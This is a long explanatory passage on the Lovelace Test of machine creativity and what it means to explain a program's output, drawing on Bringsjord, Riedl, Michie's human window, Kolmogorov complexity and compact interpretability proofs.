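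## The Lovelace Test: failure to explain as a criterion

In 2001, three researchers proposed the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes if it produces something that its own designer cannot explain. A lookup table whose author can account for every row clearly fails. The developers of a language model cannot explain most of its outputs in detail, which counts in the model's favor under this test, though developers generally regard it as a problem to solve.

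### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

The test is named after Ada Lovelace, who in 1843 published notes on the Analytical Engine, a programmable machine proposed by Charles Babbage. She wrote that it "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Later writers sometimes make this stronger, as Franceschelli and Musolesi (2021) do in *Creativity and Machine Learning* when they quote her as saying that the engine can "only" do what we know how to order. On either wording, her reason for denying that the engine originates anything is that somebody already knew how to get the result.

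Alan Turing answered Lovelace's objection in the 1950 paper that introduced the Turing Test. According to *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (Riedl, 2014), he replaced the question of whether a machine can originate anything with whether it can ever "take us by surprise". He thought computers did. He also suggested asking whether people ever do anything "really new". If the laws of nature fully determine what people do, Lovelace's objection might apply to them too.

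In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci called Turing's reply "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst, according to a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy passage that appears in Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020). They argued that programs surprise us because we are not clever or careful enough, or because the hardware occasionally goes wrong, and that the computer has not originated anything in any of these cases.

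ELIZA's crash when a user types a number supports this point. The crash would probably have surprised Weizenbaum, but nobody would have called it original once researchers had found the cause.

### The three conditions

Bringsjord and colleagues complained that the Turing Test rewards trickery, since a programmer only has to fool the judge. They wanted a test that depends on what the designer knows. As Riedl sets it out, an agent passes the Lovelace Test if and only if it meets three conditions:

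1. The agent produces an output.
2. The output results from processes the agent can repeat, and not from a fluke hardware error.
3. The designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the agent produced it.

The explanation has to draw on what is in the machine, which Every's *Can AI Write Creatively?* paraphrases as the program's design, algorithms or knowledge base.

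*The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (Gajewska, 2025) leaves out the second clause of the third condition and requires only that the designer can't explain the output. Under that version, if a designer wrote a table by hand, then lost her notes and forgot the project, her table would count as a creative agent. The original wording avoids this because someone else with the knowledge she once had could still explain the table's output.

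The test's conditions don't mention surprise or intention, though summaries of the test often do. Marks (2022), in *The Lovelace Test vs. the Turing Test*, accepts that programs often give unexpected results, but asks whether the programmer, "looking back, cannot explain" them.

A designer can fully expect her machine to write good poems and still be unable to explain how it wrote any of them. Michie expected MENACE to get better at noughts and crosses without knowing which moves it would come to favor. This distinction answers a criticism in Mind Matters' *The Challenge of Proving Creativity in AI* (2025), where the AI researcher Georgios Mappouras argues that the test contains a contradiction, because a designer who sets out to build a creative machine shouldn't be shocked when it works.

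### Tables, searches and networks under the third condition

A hand-written table easily meets the first two conditions, since it gives an output and repeats it whenever the same history recurs. It fails the third because its designer can explain any output by pointing to the row that produced it. Bringsjord described nearly this case to Mind Matters. If a programmer has typed in a sonnet and the machine prints it at a suitable moment in a conversation, the machine does not pass, because the developers know what is going on as soon as they see the sonnet.

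This verdict assumes that "explain how" means giving a trace of the steps that produced the output. Suppose the programmer copied the sonnet from a book in a language she can't read. She can explain how it got onto the screen, but not what makes it a good poem. If the third condition required a justification instead of a trace, her program would pass, and so would any hand-written rule that a physician followed without knowing why it was correct.

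The second condition rules out a hardware error at the moment of output, but it doesn't rule out a lookup table that was filled at random beforehand, because the agent can repeat the output. Only the third condition can keep such a table from passing, and only if "a random process wrote this row" counts as an explanation.

With learned tables, whether the designer can explain an output may depend on the designer's resources. Michie would have needed a log of MENACE's games to say how the red beads got into a box. If he had to identify the actual games, MENACE could pass the test just because the log had been lost. It seems more reasonable to accept a general account, such as that red became likely because the games in which it was drawn went well. But the designers of any learning system can give a similar account, namely that training adjusted its numbers until it made fewer errors. If a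 general account is enough for MENACE, it is hard to say why it isn't enough for a neural network.

A chess program that searches ahead has a complete trace of its steps, and its designers chose the formula it uses to score positions. In Mind Matters' *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve* (2022), Bringsjord says that IBM's Deep Blue had trouble judging king safety in its match against Garry Kasparov, so the engineers consulted a strong player, whom he remembers as Joel Benjamin, and improved the program. They therefore knew why it would handle such positions better, but they would have needed to know which lines of play the search had compared to explain a particular move.

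The designer of a neural network has the architecture, the weights and usually the training data. A computer can repeat every multiplication that led to an output, but she often lacks a description of those multiplications in terms a person can use. Researchers have found partial descriptions for tasks such as addition.

### How much time the designer gets

The conditions set no time limit. The figures below assume a designer who reads one item per second for eight hours a day. For the chess programs, she reads only the shortest proof that the chosen move is best.

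| Output | What she has to go through | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Action from a hand-written table | 1 row | 1 second |
| Chess move, looking four turns ahead | 2,449 positions | 41 minutes |
| Chess move, looking eight turns ahead | about 3 million positions | 104 days |
| One token from a language model with 8 billion weights | about 8 billion multiplications | about 760 years |

She could explain only the first two outputs with an afternoon for each, but with a year she could also explain the third. The two chess programs differ only in how far they look ahead, so it would be odd if one originated its moves and the other did not.

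Most designers have a computer that could quickly check the chess proof or repeat the network's multiplications. But a designer who does this has only watched a machine reproduce the output, and may understand it no better than before. Whether she has explained it depends on whether an explanation must be something a person can grasp in full.

The verdict can also change while the agent stays the same. Nobody could have said that the language model GPT-J represents numbers partly as positions on circles until researchers examined it. If "explain" means giving an account of that kind, GPT-J's correct sums came closer to passing the test before the research than after it, even though the model had not become any less original.

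### Whoever can build it can explain it

Riedl reports the objection that no agent can beat the test, because anyone with the resources to build an agent could explain what it does, given enough time. This would be true even of an agent that learns, since one can deduce what data it would have needed to produce the output.

Building something doesn't always bring this much understanding. A programmer who has computed a chess endgame table knows exactly how she did it, but that doesn't make a forced win of 243 moves any easier to follow. Deducing suitable data isn't enough either. As the red beads show, very different games can leave a matchbox in the same state, so a designer might deduce a history that never happened.

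If a trace is enough to explain a program's output, however, the objection succeeds. Every program works through definite steps, and someone with unlimited time could repeat them all, using the same random numbers if she had kept them. No program could then pass the test.

Bringsjord seems content that a machine may never pass the Lovelace Test, and according to a Vice article, that is exactly the point from his perspective. After a chatbot posing as a Ukrainian teenager had supposedly passed the Turing Test, he told Vice that engineers know what to expect from their systems and are "completely unsurprised, because it's all mechanical". He also said that anyone who thinks intelligence involves free will of the most autonomous sort will find it hard to see how machines could have it.

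That answer is hard to reconcile with his view of people. Bringsjord told Mind Matters that neuroscientists have no idea how John Updike's brain came up with a given page of *The Witches of Eastwick*, and that machines will deserve attention when their designers are equally unable to explain what they produce. But if a brain is also mechanical, an observer with enough knowledge and time could trace how Updike produced the page, and Updike would fail the test too. Bringsjord can avoid this because he believes, as he explains in the 2022 interview, that the human mind does things no algorithm can do. The difference between Updike and a computer then rests on that disputed belief, and designers' ability to explain their machines is weak evidence for or against it.

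### Black boxes and AlphaGo

The opposite objection is that neural networks pass the test too easily. If nobody can explain how a network produced an output, the third condition seems to hold whether the output is a poem or a misread road sign, so the test would measure how little the designers know.

*Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) comes close to accepting this result. It argues that generative models, which learn from examples to produce new text or images, are closer to passing because their output does not come from an expert. It also adds a requirement that the system be able to tell itself apart from others, including its creator, and claim the work as its own. A lookup table could meet part of this requirement with a row that outputs "I wrote that".

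In the second part of Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), Bringsjord expected defenders of machine learning to argue that, since he had criticized their systems as black boxes, the systems must satisfy one of his criteria. He thought this argument would be somewhat dishonest, but he agreed that the systems are black boxes.

His interviewer, Robert Marks, asked about AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol partly through a move that went against all convention. Bringsjord answered that a simple search algorithm on a fast enough machine would be invincible at Go and would keep making moves that mystified people, so a mysterious move is no sign of creativity. He accepted that AlphaGo works differently, through a gradual learning process that people can't follow either. But he set it aside because the task is "intrinsically easy", meaning that an algorithm for perfect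 play exists. He said the same of cars that learn to stay in their lane, since people know what function the car has to learn even if they don't know how it learned to approximate it.

The first part of this argument is convincing, since an endgame table also makes mystifying moves and nobody thinks it is creative. The second part changes the question, because the third condition requires the designer to explain how this agent produced this output. A perfect strategy that nobody has the time to compute doesn't explain a move by a program that didn't use it. Bringsjord has in effect added a condition that the task be one people don't know how to reduce to an algorithm, and he suggests writing a novel.

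By 2022 Bringsjord had made this extra demand explicit. A machine must first produce a remarkable artifact that nothing before it anticipated, as he thinks Proust did with his prose. Then everyone who knows the system must examine it, down to the code, and swear that "we have no clue how the machine is doing this". In his view, Deep Blue, AlphaGo and Watson (the quiz-playing system that his co-author Ferrucci later helped build at IBM) meet neither condition.

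He also answered the black-box objection differently, saying that we do know what is inside a learning system because engineers set up the learning process and chose the data. He thought the engineers' records would show that they knew AlphaGo would work. Such records would be good evidence that they could predict its success, but wouldn't show that they could explain its unconventional move. His answer is also hard to reconcile with his remark two years earlier that people can't follow how AlphaGo learns.

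### An ideal observer

Bringsjord told Mind Matters that machine learning had made him want to update the test. A single developer, and perhaps even a team, may not understand everything about a modern system. He would replace the designer with an ideal observer who has "total command of everything that's gone into this system". If even this observer can't explain what the machine did, the machine has done something astonishing.

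Giving the observer every weight and unlimited time removes the problem of ignorance, since lost logs and busy engineers no longer matter. But it brings back the first objection, because such an observer can trace any output of any program. For the observer to fail, the test has to demand more than a trace, such as a short reason that covers many outputs. But then agents that nobody would call creative can pass. For example, a chain of randomly chosen logic gates may have no description shorter than a list of the gates, so even a perfect observer could give no general reason for its outputs.

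The result for a given agent therefore depends on two choices that the conditions leave open:

| | A trace is enough | A short general reason is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Designer with limited time | Large searches and networks pass | Most networks pass, and so do some tables |
| Ideal observer | Nothing passes | Agents with no short description pass |

A small hand-written table with sensible rules fails in all four cases, which is consistent with the view that such tables are easy to explain. But it is the only kind of agent here for which every version of the test gives the same result.

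### Verdicts from 2025

Much of the recent commentary comes from Mind Matters, whose publisher speaks of "the enduring truth of human exceptionalism", so it is not a neutral sample. Mind Matters (2025) stated in May that no AI system had passed the test, because even the transformer, the design behind today's language models, behaves "entirely within the expectations of its designers". This is plausible at a general level, since the designers expected the model to predict text. But a model can produce the expected kind of output without anyone knowing how. For example, the designers did not plan the separate paths that researchers later found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one for the last digit of a sum and one for its rough size.

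In August, Mind Matters' *Is AI Truly Creative?* (2025) repeated that no AI had "demonstrably" met the standard. It proposed a more objective one, solving a famous open problem in mathematics without human guidance. Such a proof would certainly be a remarkable artifact. But mathematicians check a proof by reading its steps, and from this they learn that the theorem is true, not how a network came up with the idea, so the third condition would still be undecided.

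Mappouras points out that it would be hard to show that an output was new, because researchers would have to search everything the model had learned from. Marks agrees with him that a program can surprise its maker simply because it is complicated, and both think a creative machine would have to produce a new kind of function. That requirement and Bringsjord's demand for an unanticipated artifact are both about the product, and a designer's inability to explain an output doesn't show that it meets either one.

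Gajewska moves further from the original Lovelace Test. She showed 46 Polish master's students in cognitive or computer science paintings by people and images generated by DALL-E 2. Under some conditions they did no better than chance at picking out the machine's work, and they rated it about as highly as the human work. She describes the study as combining the Turing and Lovelace tests, but nobody asked DALL-E 2's designers to explain an image, so a table of stored pictures would have done just as well.

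### Riedl's replacement

R&D World reports that Riedl thought the original test lacked clear or measurable parameters. His Lovelace 2.0 Test leaves out the designer. A human evaluator chooses a type of artifact, such as a story, and a set of requirements. The agent passes if the evaluator is satisfied that the result meets them, and a referee can veto requests that would be unrealistic for an average person. Riedl's example is a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct him, and she saves the world with the help of a talking cat. The result only has to be as good as an unskilled person could manage.

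To compare agents, each evaluator starts with one requirement and adds another in every round until the agent fails. The agent's score is the average, over all evaluators, of the round in which it failed. If an agent fails in rounds 3, 4 and 5 with three evaluators, it scores 4. (Riedl calls this the mean number of challenges passed, although that would be 3 here.) There is no threshold score at which an agent counts as intelligent.

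The requirements are meant to prevent a program from passing with stored answers. If an evaluator picks ten requirements from a list of only 1,000, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible requests, far too many for anyone to write a story for each. But this obstacle is only practical, since an imaginary table like Block's, with a suitable story for every request, would pass Lovelace 2.0 with the highest possible score. It would still fail the original test if its authors could say who wrote each story.

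## Proposals for where explanation ends

The Lovelace Test does not specify how long the designer has to explain the agent or what kind of explanation she must give. Other proposals are more definite. Michie's depends on how much a person can remember and calculate. Another requires an explanation of a whole table to be shorter than the table. A more recent proposal is that someone who understands a network should be able to prove, with little work, that it does its job.

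### Michie's human window

The more answers a program stores, the less it has to calculate. In *The Creative Computer*, Michie and Johnston (1984) place programs on a line from look-up, where most answers are stored, to look-ahead, where almost none are. In a narrow band between the two, both the memory and the calculation are on a human scale. They call this band the human window, and argue that people can understand only the programs inside it.

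Someone who asks "why?" gets a poor answer at either extreme, because with a lookup table there is only the entry to point to, and nobody can take in a list of the million positions a search program considered.

In 1977, Ken Thompson brought a table of about four million entries for the chess endgame of queen against rook to a conference in Toronto. Two strong players, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, took the queen and repeatedly failed to win, as Walter Browne also did. They wanted to know why the table's defense kept separating the rook from its king, but the only answer was that the moves were in the table.

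van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, divide Michie's idea into two requirements. A person must be able to carry out the method and also to see why it works. They compare four programs for queen against rook:

1. Look up each position in a table of moves.
2. Search every line of play to the end of the game.
3. Use rules that give a move for each class of positions.
4. Use rules that give a short-term goal for each class of positions, and search only as far as that goal.

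Anyone could use the table if it were printed like a telephone directory, but its entries contain no reasons. The full search is easy to understand, since it needs only the rules of chess and the fact that what is good for one side is bad for the other, but nobody can work through it by hand beyond the first few moves. The third and fourth programs can be both understood and carried out by a person.

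Short-term goals greatly reduce calculation. If each side has ten moves to choose from, a search 12 turns deep covers a trillion positions, while three searches of four turns each cover 30,000. The goals also provide reasons for moves, for example that the stronger side must first drive the enemy king to the edge of the board.

### What the figures exclude

Michie and Johnston give estimates for the human side, which they say could be off by about 50 percent:

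| Ability | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Taking in information | 30 bits per second |
| Information stored by age 50 | 10¹⁰ bits |
| Mental discriminations during intellectual work | 18 per second |
| Items in short-term memory | 7 |
| Time to recall an item from long-term memory | 2 seconds |

A four-turn chess search covers 1.5 million positions. At 18 positions per second, a person would need almost 24 hours to go through them, and she would have to keep track of them with only seven places in short-term memory. Deep searches are therefore clearly outside the window of what a person can follow.

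The memory figures are a weaker reason to exclude Thompson's table. Each row needs about 22 bits for the position and 5 for the move, so the table takes roughly 108 million bits, or about 1 percent of what Michie and Johnston think a person can store. At 30 bits per second, a person could memorize it in 1,000 hours and would then play perfectly without knowing why any of the moves was good. The table's lack of concepts is therefore a bigger problem than its size. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) similarly suggests that people struggle with models that cannot provide abstract descriptions.

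A system that works outside the window can cause practical problems. In the 1970s, according to van Emden and Vellino, the steel company Hoogovens put a rolling mill under computer control and kept human operators to step in if something went wrong. The operators could not understand what the system was doing, so they were tempted to intervene when it was working well. Once they learned to hold back, they failed to intervene when they should have.

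Michie and Johnston discuss the objection that a machine should work in whatever way is most efficient for it, since there is no point in copying the limits of the human brain. They accept that a program inside the window may perform worse, but think comprehensible systems are worth the loss because computers keep getting cheaper.

The objection that the window may be empty for some tasks is harder to answer. *High-Road and Low-Road Programs* (Michie, 1982) describes problems for which every short enough program is too slow and every fast enough program is too large. Michie adds that a human expert could usually find an acceptable approximate answer. But an approximate method may not explain the exact moves in an ending that takes 243 moves to win.

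### Testing the window on people

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a practical test that Michie proposed in 1988 for the most demanding kind of machine learning, which he called ultra-strong. To pass, the machine must communicate what it has learned in a way that measurably improves people's own performance.

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues applied this test to noughts and crosses and to a version of it disguised as a game about islands and resources. All participants practised on positions and then saw the correct answers. Some also saw explanations based on rules a program had learned. One rule was that a player can force a win in two moves by reaching a position where she has two pairs and her opponent has none. A pair is two marks in a line whose third square is empty.

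Ai and colleagues expected explanations to help only within two limits. The first is on how much there is to learn. With m rule templates, p concepts and up to j conditions per rule, there are about mⁿp⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ possible programs with n rules. With four templates, five concepts and two conditions, each extra rule multiplies the possibilities by 500. The second limit is on the mental work of applying the rules, which the team estimates by adding up the symbols a person must handle. A board counts as 10 symbols, one for each square and one for the board itself, and finding a legal move counts as 34. Counting pairs reduces this work because the player doesn't have to search as far ahead.

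Participants who saw explanations within both limits did significantly better than those who learned alone, while explanations that broke the limits made people do significantly worse, even though the explanations were correct. The limits vary between groups of people, so these results from two small games do not establish where the limits lie in general.

### Shorter than the table

The three reflex rules explain the vacuum cleaner's table because they are far shorter than the table and produce every row. This suggests that a table has a global explanation only if some exact description of it is shorter than the table. This test does not depend on the reader.

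Kolmogorov complexity makes this precise. It is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints the table. This length depends on the programming language, but changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, because the program can start with a translator from the old language to the new one.

A table can also be partly regular. Suppose the ten-step vacuum table, which has 1,398,100 rows, follows the three rules except for 140 slips. At 2 bits per action, the table takes about 2.8 million bits. A shorter description gives the rules and lists the slips, with 21 bits to locate each slip and 2 bits for its action. The list takes only 3,220 bits. This description also separates the rows that have a general reason from those that don't.

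Most possible tables have no such description, as a count of short programs shows. The vacuum cleaner's three-step table has 84 rows and so takes 168 bits, which means there are 2¹⁶⁸ ways to fill it. A program that shortens the table by more than 10 bits can have at most 157 bits. The number of programs that short is at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁵⁷ = 2¹⁵⁸ − 1

Each program prints at most one table, so fewer than 2¹⁵⁸ of the 2¹⁶⁸ tables can have such a program, which is less than one in 1,024. The same bound holds for tables of any length n, because there are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs for 2ⁿ tables. By the same reasoning, fewer than one table in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits.

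Claude Shannon proved a similar result for circuits in 1949, showing that almost all functions of n yes-or-no inputs need on the order of 2ⁿ/n gates. With 20 switches as inputs, circuits with 30,000 gates can compute fewer than one table in 10⁸⁵⁰⁰, although the table that reports whether an odd number of switches are on needs only 19 gates. Ginsberg's argument against universal plans uses the same kind of count.

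Chapman's reply to Ginsberg applies here too, since designers rarely want an arbitrary table. But a designer who can't find a short description usually can't be sure that none exists, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. Suppose one could. A short program could then use it to search all possible tables in order and print the first with a complexity of more than a million bits. But that program would be much shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the table's complexity.

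### When a short program does not help

A short program can be as hard to understand as the table it prints. The procedure that fills Thompson's table describes it exactly and is far shorter than its four million entries, but it would not have helped Berliner and Day find a winning plan. Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time. Van Emden and Vellino estimate that a program to search the whole game of chess would be only about 10,000 bytes long, but nobody could run it to the end.

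The problem is even clearer with a pseudo-random number generator, a short program that turns a starting number into a long series of digits with no visible pattern. Someone could use it to fill a table of a million rows from a 64-bit starting number. The table would have a short description from which anyone could reproduce every row, but the description would give no reason for the action in any of them.

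Attempts to shorten real tables have had similar trouble. Researchers used a learning program to produce decision trees for classifying chess endgame positions, but according to Ai and colleagues, the trees were so complex that chess experts found them difficult to understand.

Explaining a single output does not require a short description of the whole table. Someone who writes 50 unrelated rows by hand, such as a list of which colleague to call about which machine, can give a good reason for each row even if no rule covers them all.

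### Ruling out a lookup table

An observer who knows how long a program is may also be able to rule out that it is a lookup table. She can't do this by testing inputs alone, because however many she tries, a table containing just those inputs and their outputs would have behaved the same way. But a table gets longer with each input it covers, while a program that computes its answers stays the same length.

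Suppose a program one million bits long gives the right outputs for k inputs, and the inputs and outputs are all different. A table would have to store 2k distinct items, which take an average of at least log₂(2k) bits each, so it needs at least 2k log₂(2k) bits. This exceeds one million when k reaches about 31,500. Once the observer has tested that many inputs, she can conclude that the program is not a table of them.

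A more compact table could list only the outputs, in a fixed order, which raises the number of tests she needs to about 63,000. If outputs repeat, she needs even more. A table for the 20 switches stores only one bit per row, so she would have to test more than a million of the 1,048,576 combinations to rule out such a table for a program of this length.

The argument works only if a lookup table stores each output separately. If "lookup table" also covers any compressed version, every program that computes the right answers counts as one, and the distinction disappears. Ruling out a table doesn't show what the program does instead. It might give a wrong answer on the next input, or it might combine calculation with a smaller table, as people do when they multiply long numbers using memorized times tables.

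Van Emden and Vellino make a similar argument from size against John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following written instructions. They simplify the room to a library that contains a reply to every message, and object that such a library, like Block's table, would be too large to exist.

### Explanation as a compact proof

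Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measure an explanation of a network by how well it helps prove that the network's accuracy over all inputs is at least some number b. A good explanation should lead to a short proof with b close to the true accuracy. The team estimates a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations a computer needs to calculate b.

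Anyone can prove the network's exact accuracy by running it on every input, without understanding how it works. This exhaustive check is the baseline that an explanation has to beat. It treats the network like a lookup table, because it doesn't use the network's behavior on one input to predict its behavior on another.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small networks to report the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. Each network has one attention head, which gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4. If the input is 12, 40, 41, 7, then 41 gets about 77 percent of the attention and 40 gets nearly all the rest, so the network favors 41.

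This structure lets the team skip most of the inputs. The network's output for four different numbers is roughly a blend of its outputs for simpler lists. If it is right about certain lists with at most three different numbers, it must also be right about the original. For 5, 9, 50, 20, these simpler lists include 5, 5, 50, 20 and 9, 9, 50, 20. An even shorter proof groups similar cases and assumes the worst about each group. These are the average results:

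| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler lists | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Group similar cases | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third takes only 16 times less work than the second, and its guarantee is 25 points lower. Understanding the network makes a large difference even between proofs of about the same length. For example, without a refinement based on knowing which quantities barely vary, the third proof would guarantee only 34.9 percent.

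The guarantees fall because a proof must allow for the worst case in everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose an explanation ignores 100 small terms, each either +0.1 or −0.1. If the signs are random, the terms mostly cancel and their total is usually around 1 in size. Without an explanation of why they cancel, the proof must allow for a total as large as 10. In one of the team's proofs, small errors in several matrices combined into a worst case orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

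Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short reason why such errors don't build up in a network. If so, a good explanation might still lead to a poor proof. They suggest future work could use estimates of what typically happens instead of worst-case guarantees. They also acknowledge that they tested the method only on very simple networks and that the proofs led to no new kind of insight into them.

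The method also needs a formal definition of success, which is easy to give for finding the largest of four numbers but not for a conversation. A proof that is compact for a computer can still be far too long for a person. Someone doing one operation per second for eight hours a day would need more than three years to work through the proof that guarantees 95.31 percent.

Actual lookup tables do badly by this measure. To prove that a table is right on 95 percent of its inputs, a designer has to read at least 95 percent of the rows, because any row she skips could be wrong. Each output depends on only one row, which makes it easy to trace, but also means she can't use the rows she has read to check the rest.

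### Four agents under each proposal

The proposals conflict even on simple agents. The table compares a times table up to 12 × 12, Thompson's endgame table, a million-row table filled by tossing coins, and a program that plays queen against rook by searching to the end of the game.

| Agent | Inside the human window? | Shorter description? | Proof shorter than checking every case? |
|---|---|---|---|
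| Times table | Yes | Yes | No |
| Endgame table | No, it contains no reasons | Yes | No |
| Random table | No, it contains no reasons | Almost certainly not | No |
| Search program | No, it calculates too much | Yes, the program itself | Yes |

Children learn the times table by heart and can check any entry by repeated addition. Storing its 144 products at 8 bits each takes 1,152 bits. A line of Python code can print them in about 420 bits, but only because Python already contains instructions for multiplying. Proving that every stored entry is correct requires checking each one, but this hardly matters when there are only 144.

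It matters more for the endgame table. The program that fills it is short, and someone can prove the program correct without looking at any entries. But to show that a stored copy is correct, they have to check all four million entries, for example by comparing each one with the entries for the positions one move later.

The random table fails by every standard. A designer can still say that a coin toss produced any given row, which is a complete account of how the row came about. If the table had only ten rows, a person could also easily memorize and use it, but she would still have no reason for any entry.

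The search program does well on everything except the human window. A short proof shows that it plays perfectly. It is right about positions where the game is over. If it is right about every position it can reach in one move, it will also choose correctly in the current position, because it picks the best of them. This proof covers every position, but Berliner could not learn from it why the rook should leave its king.
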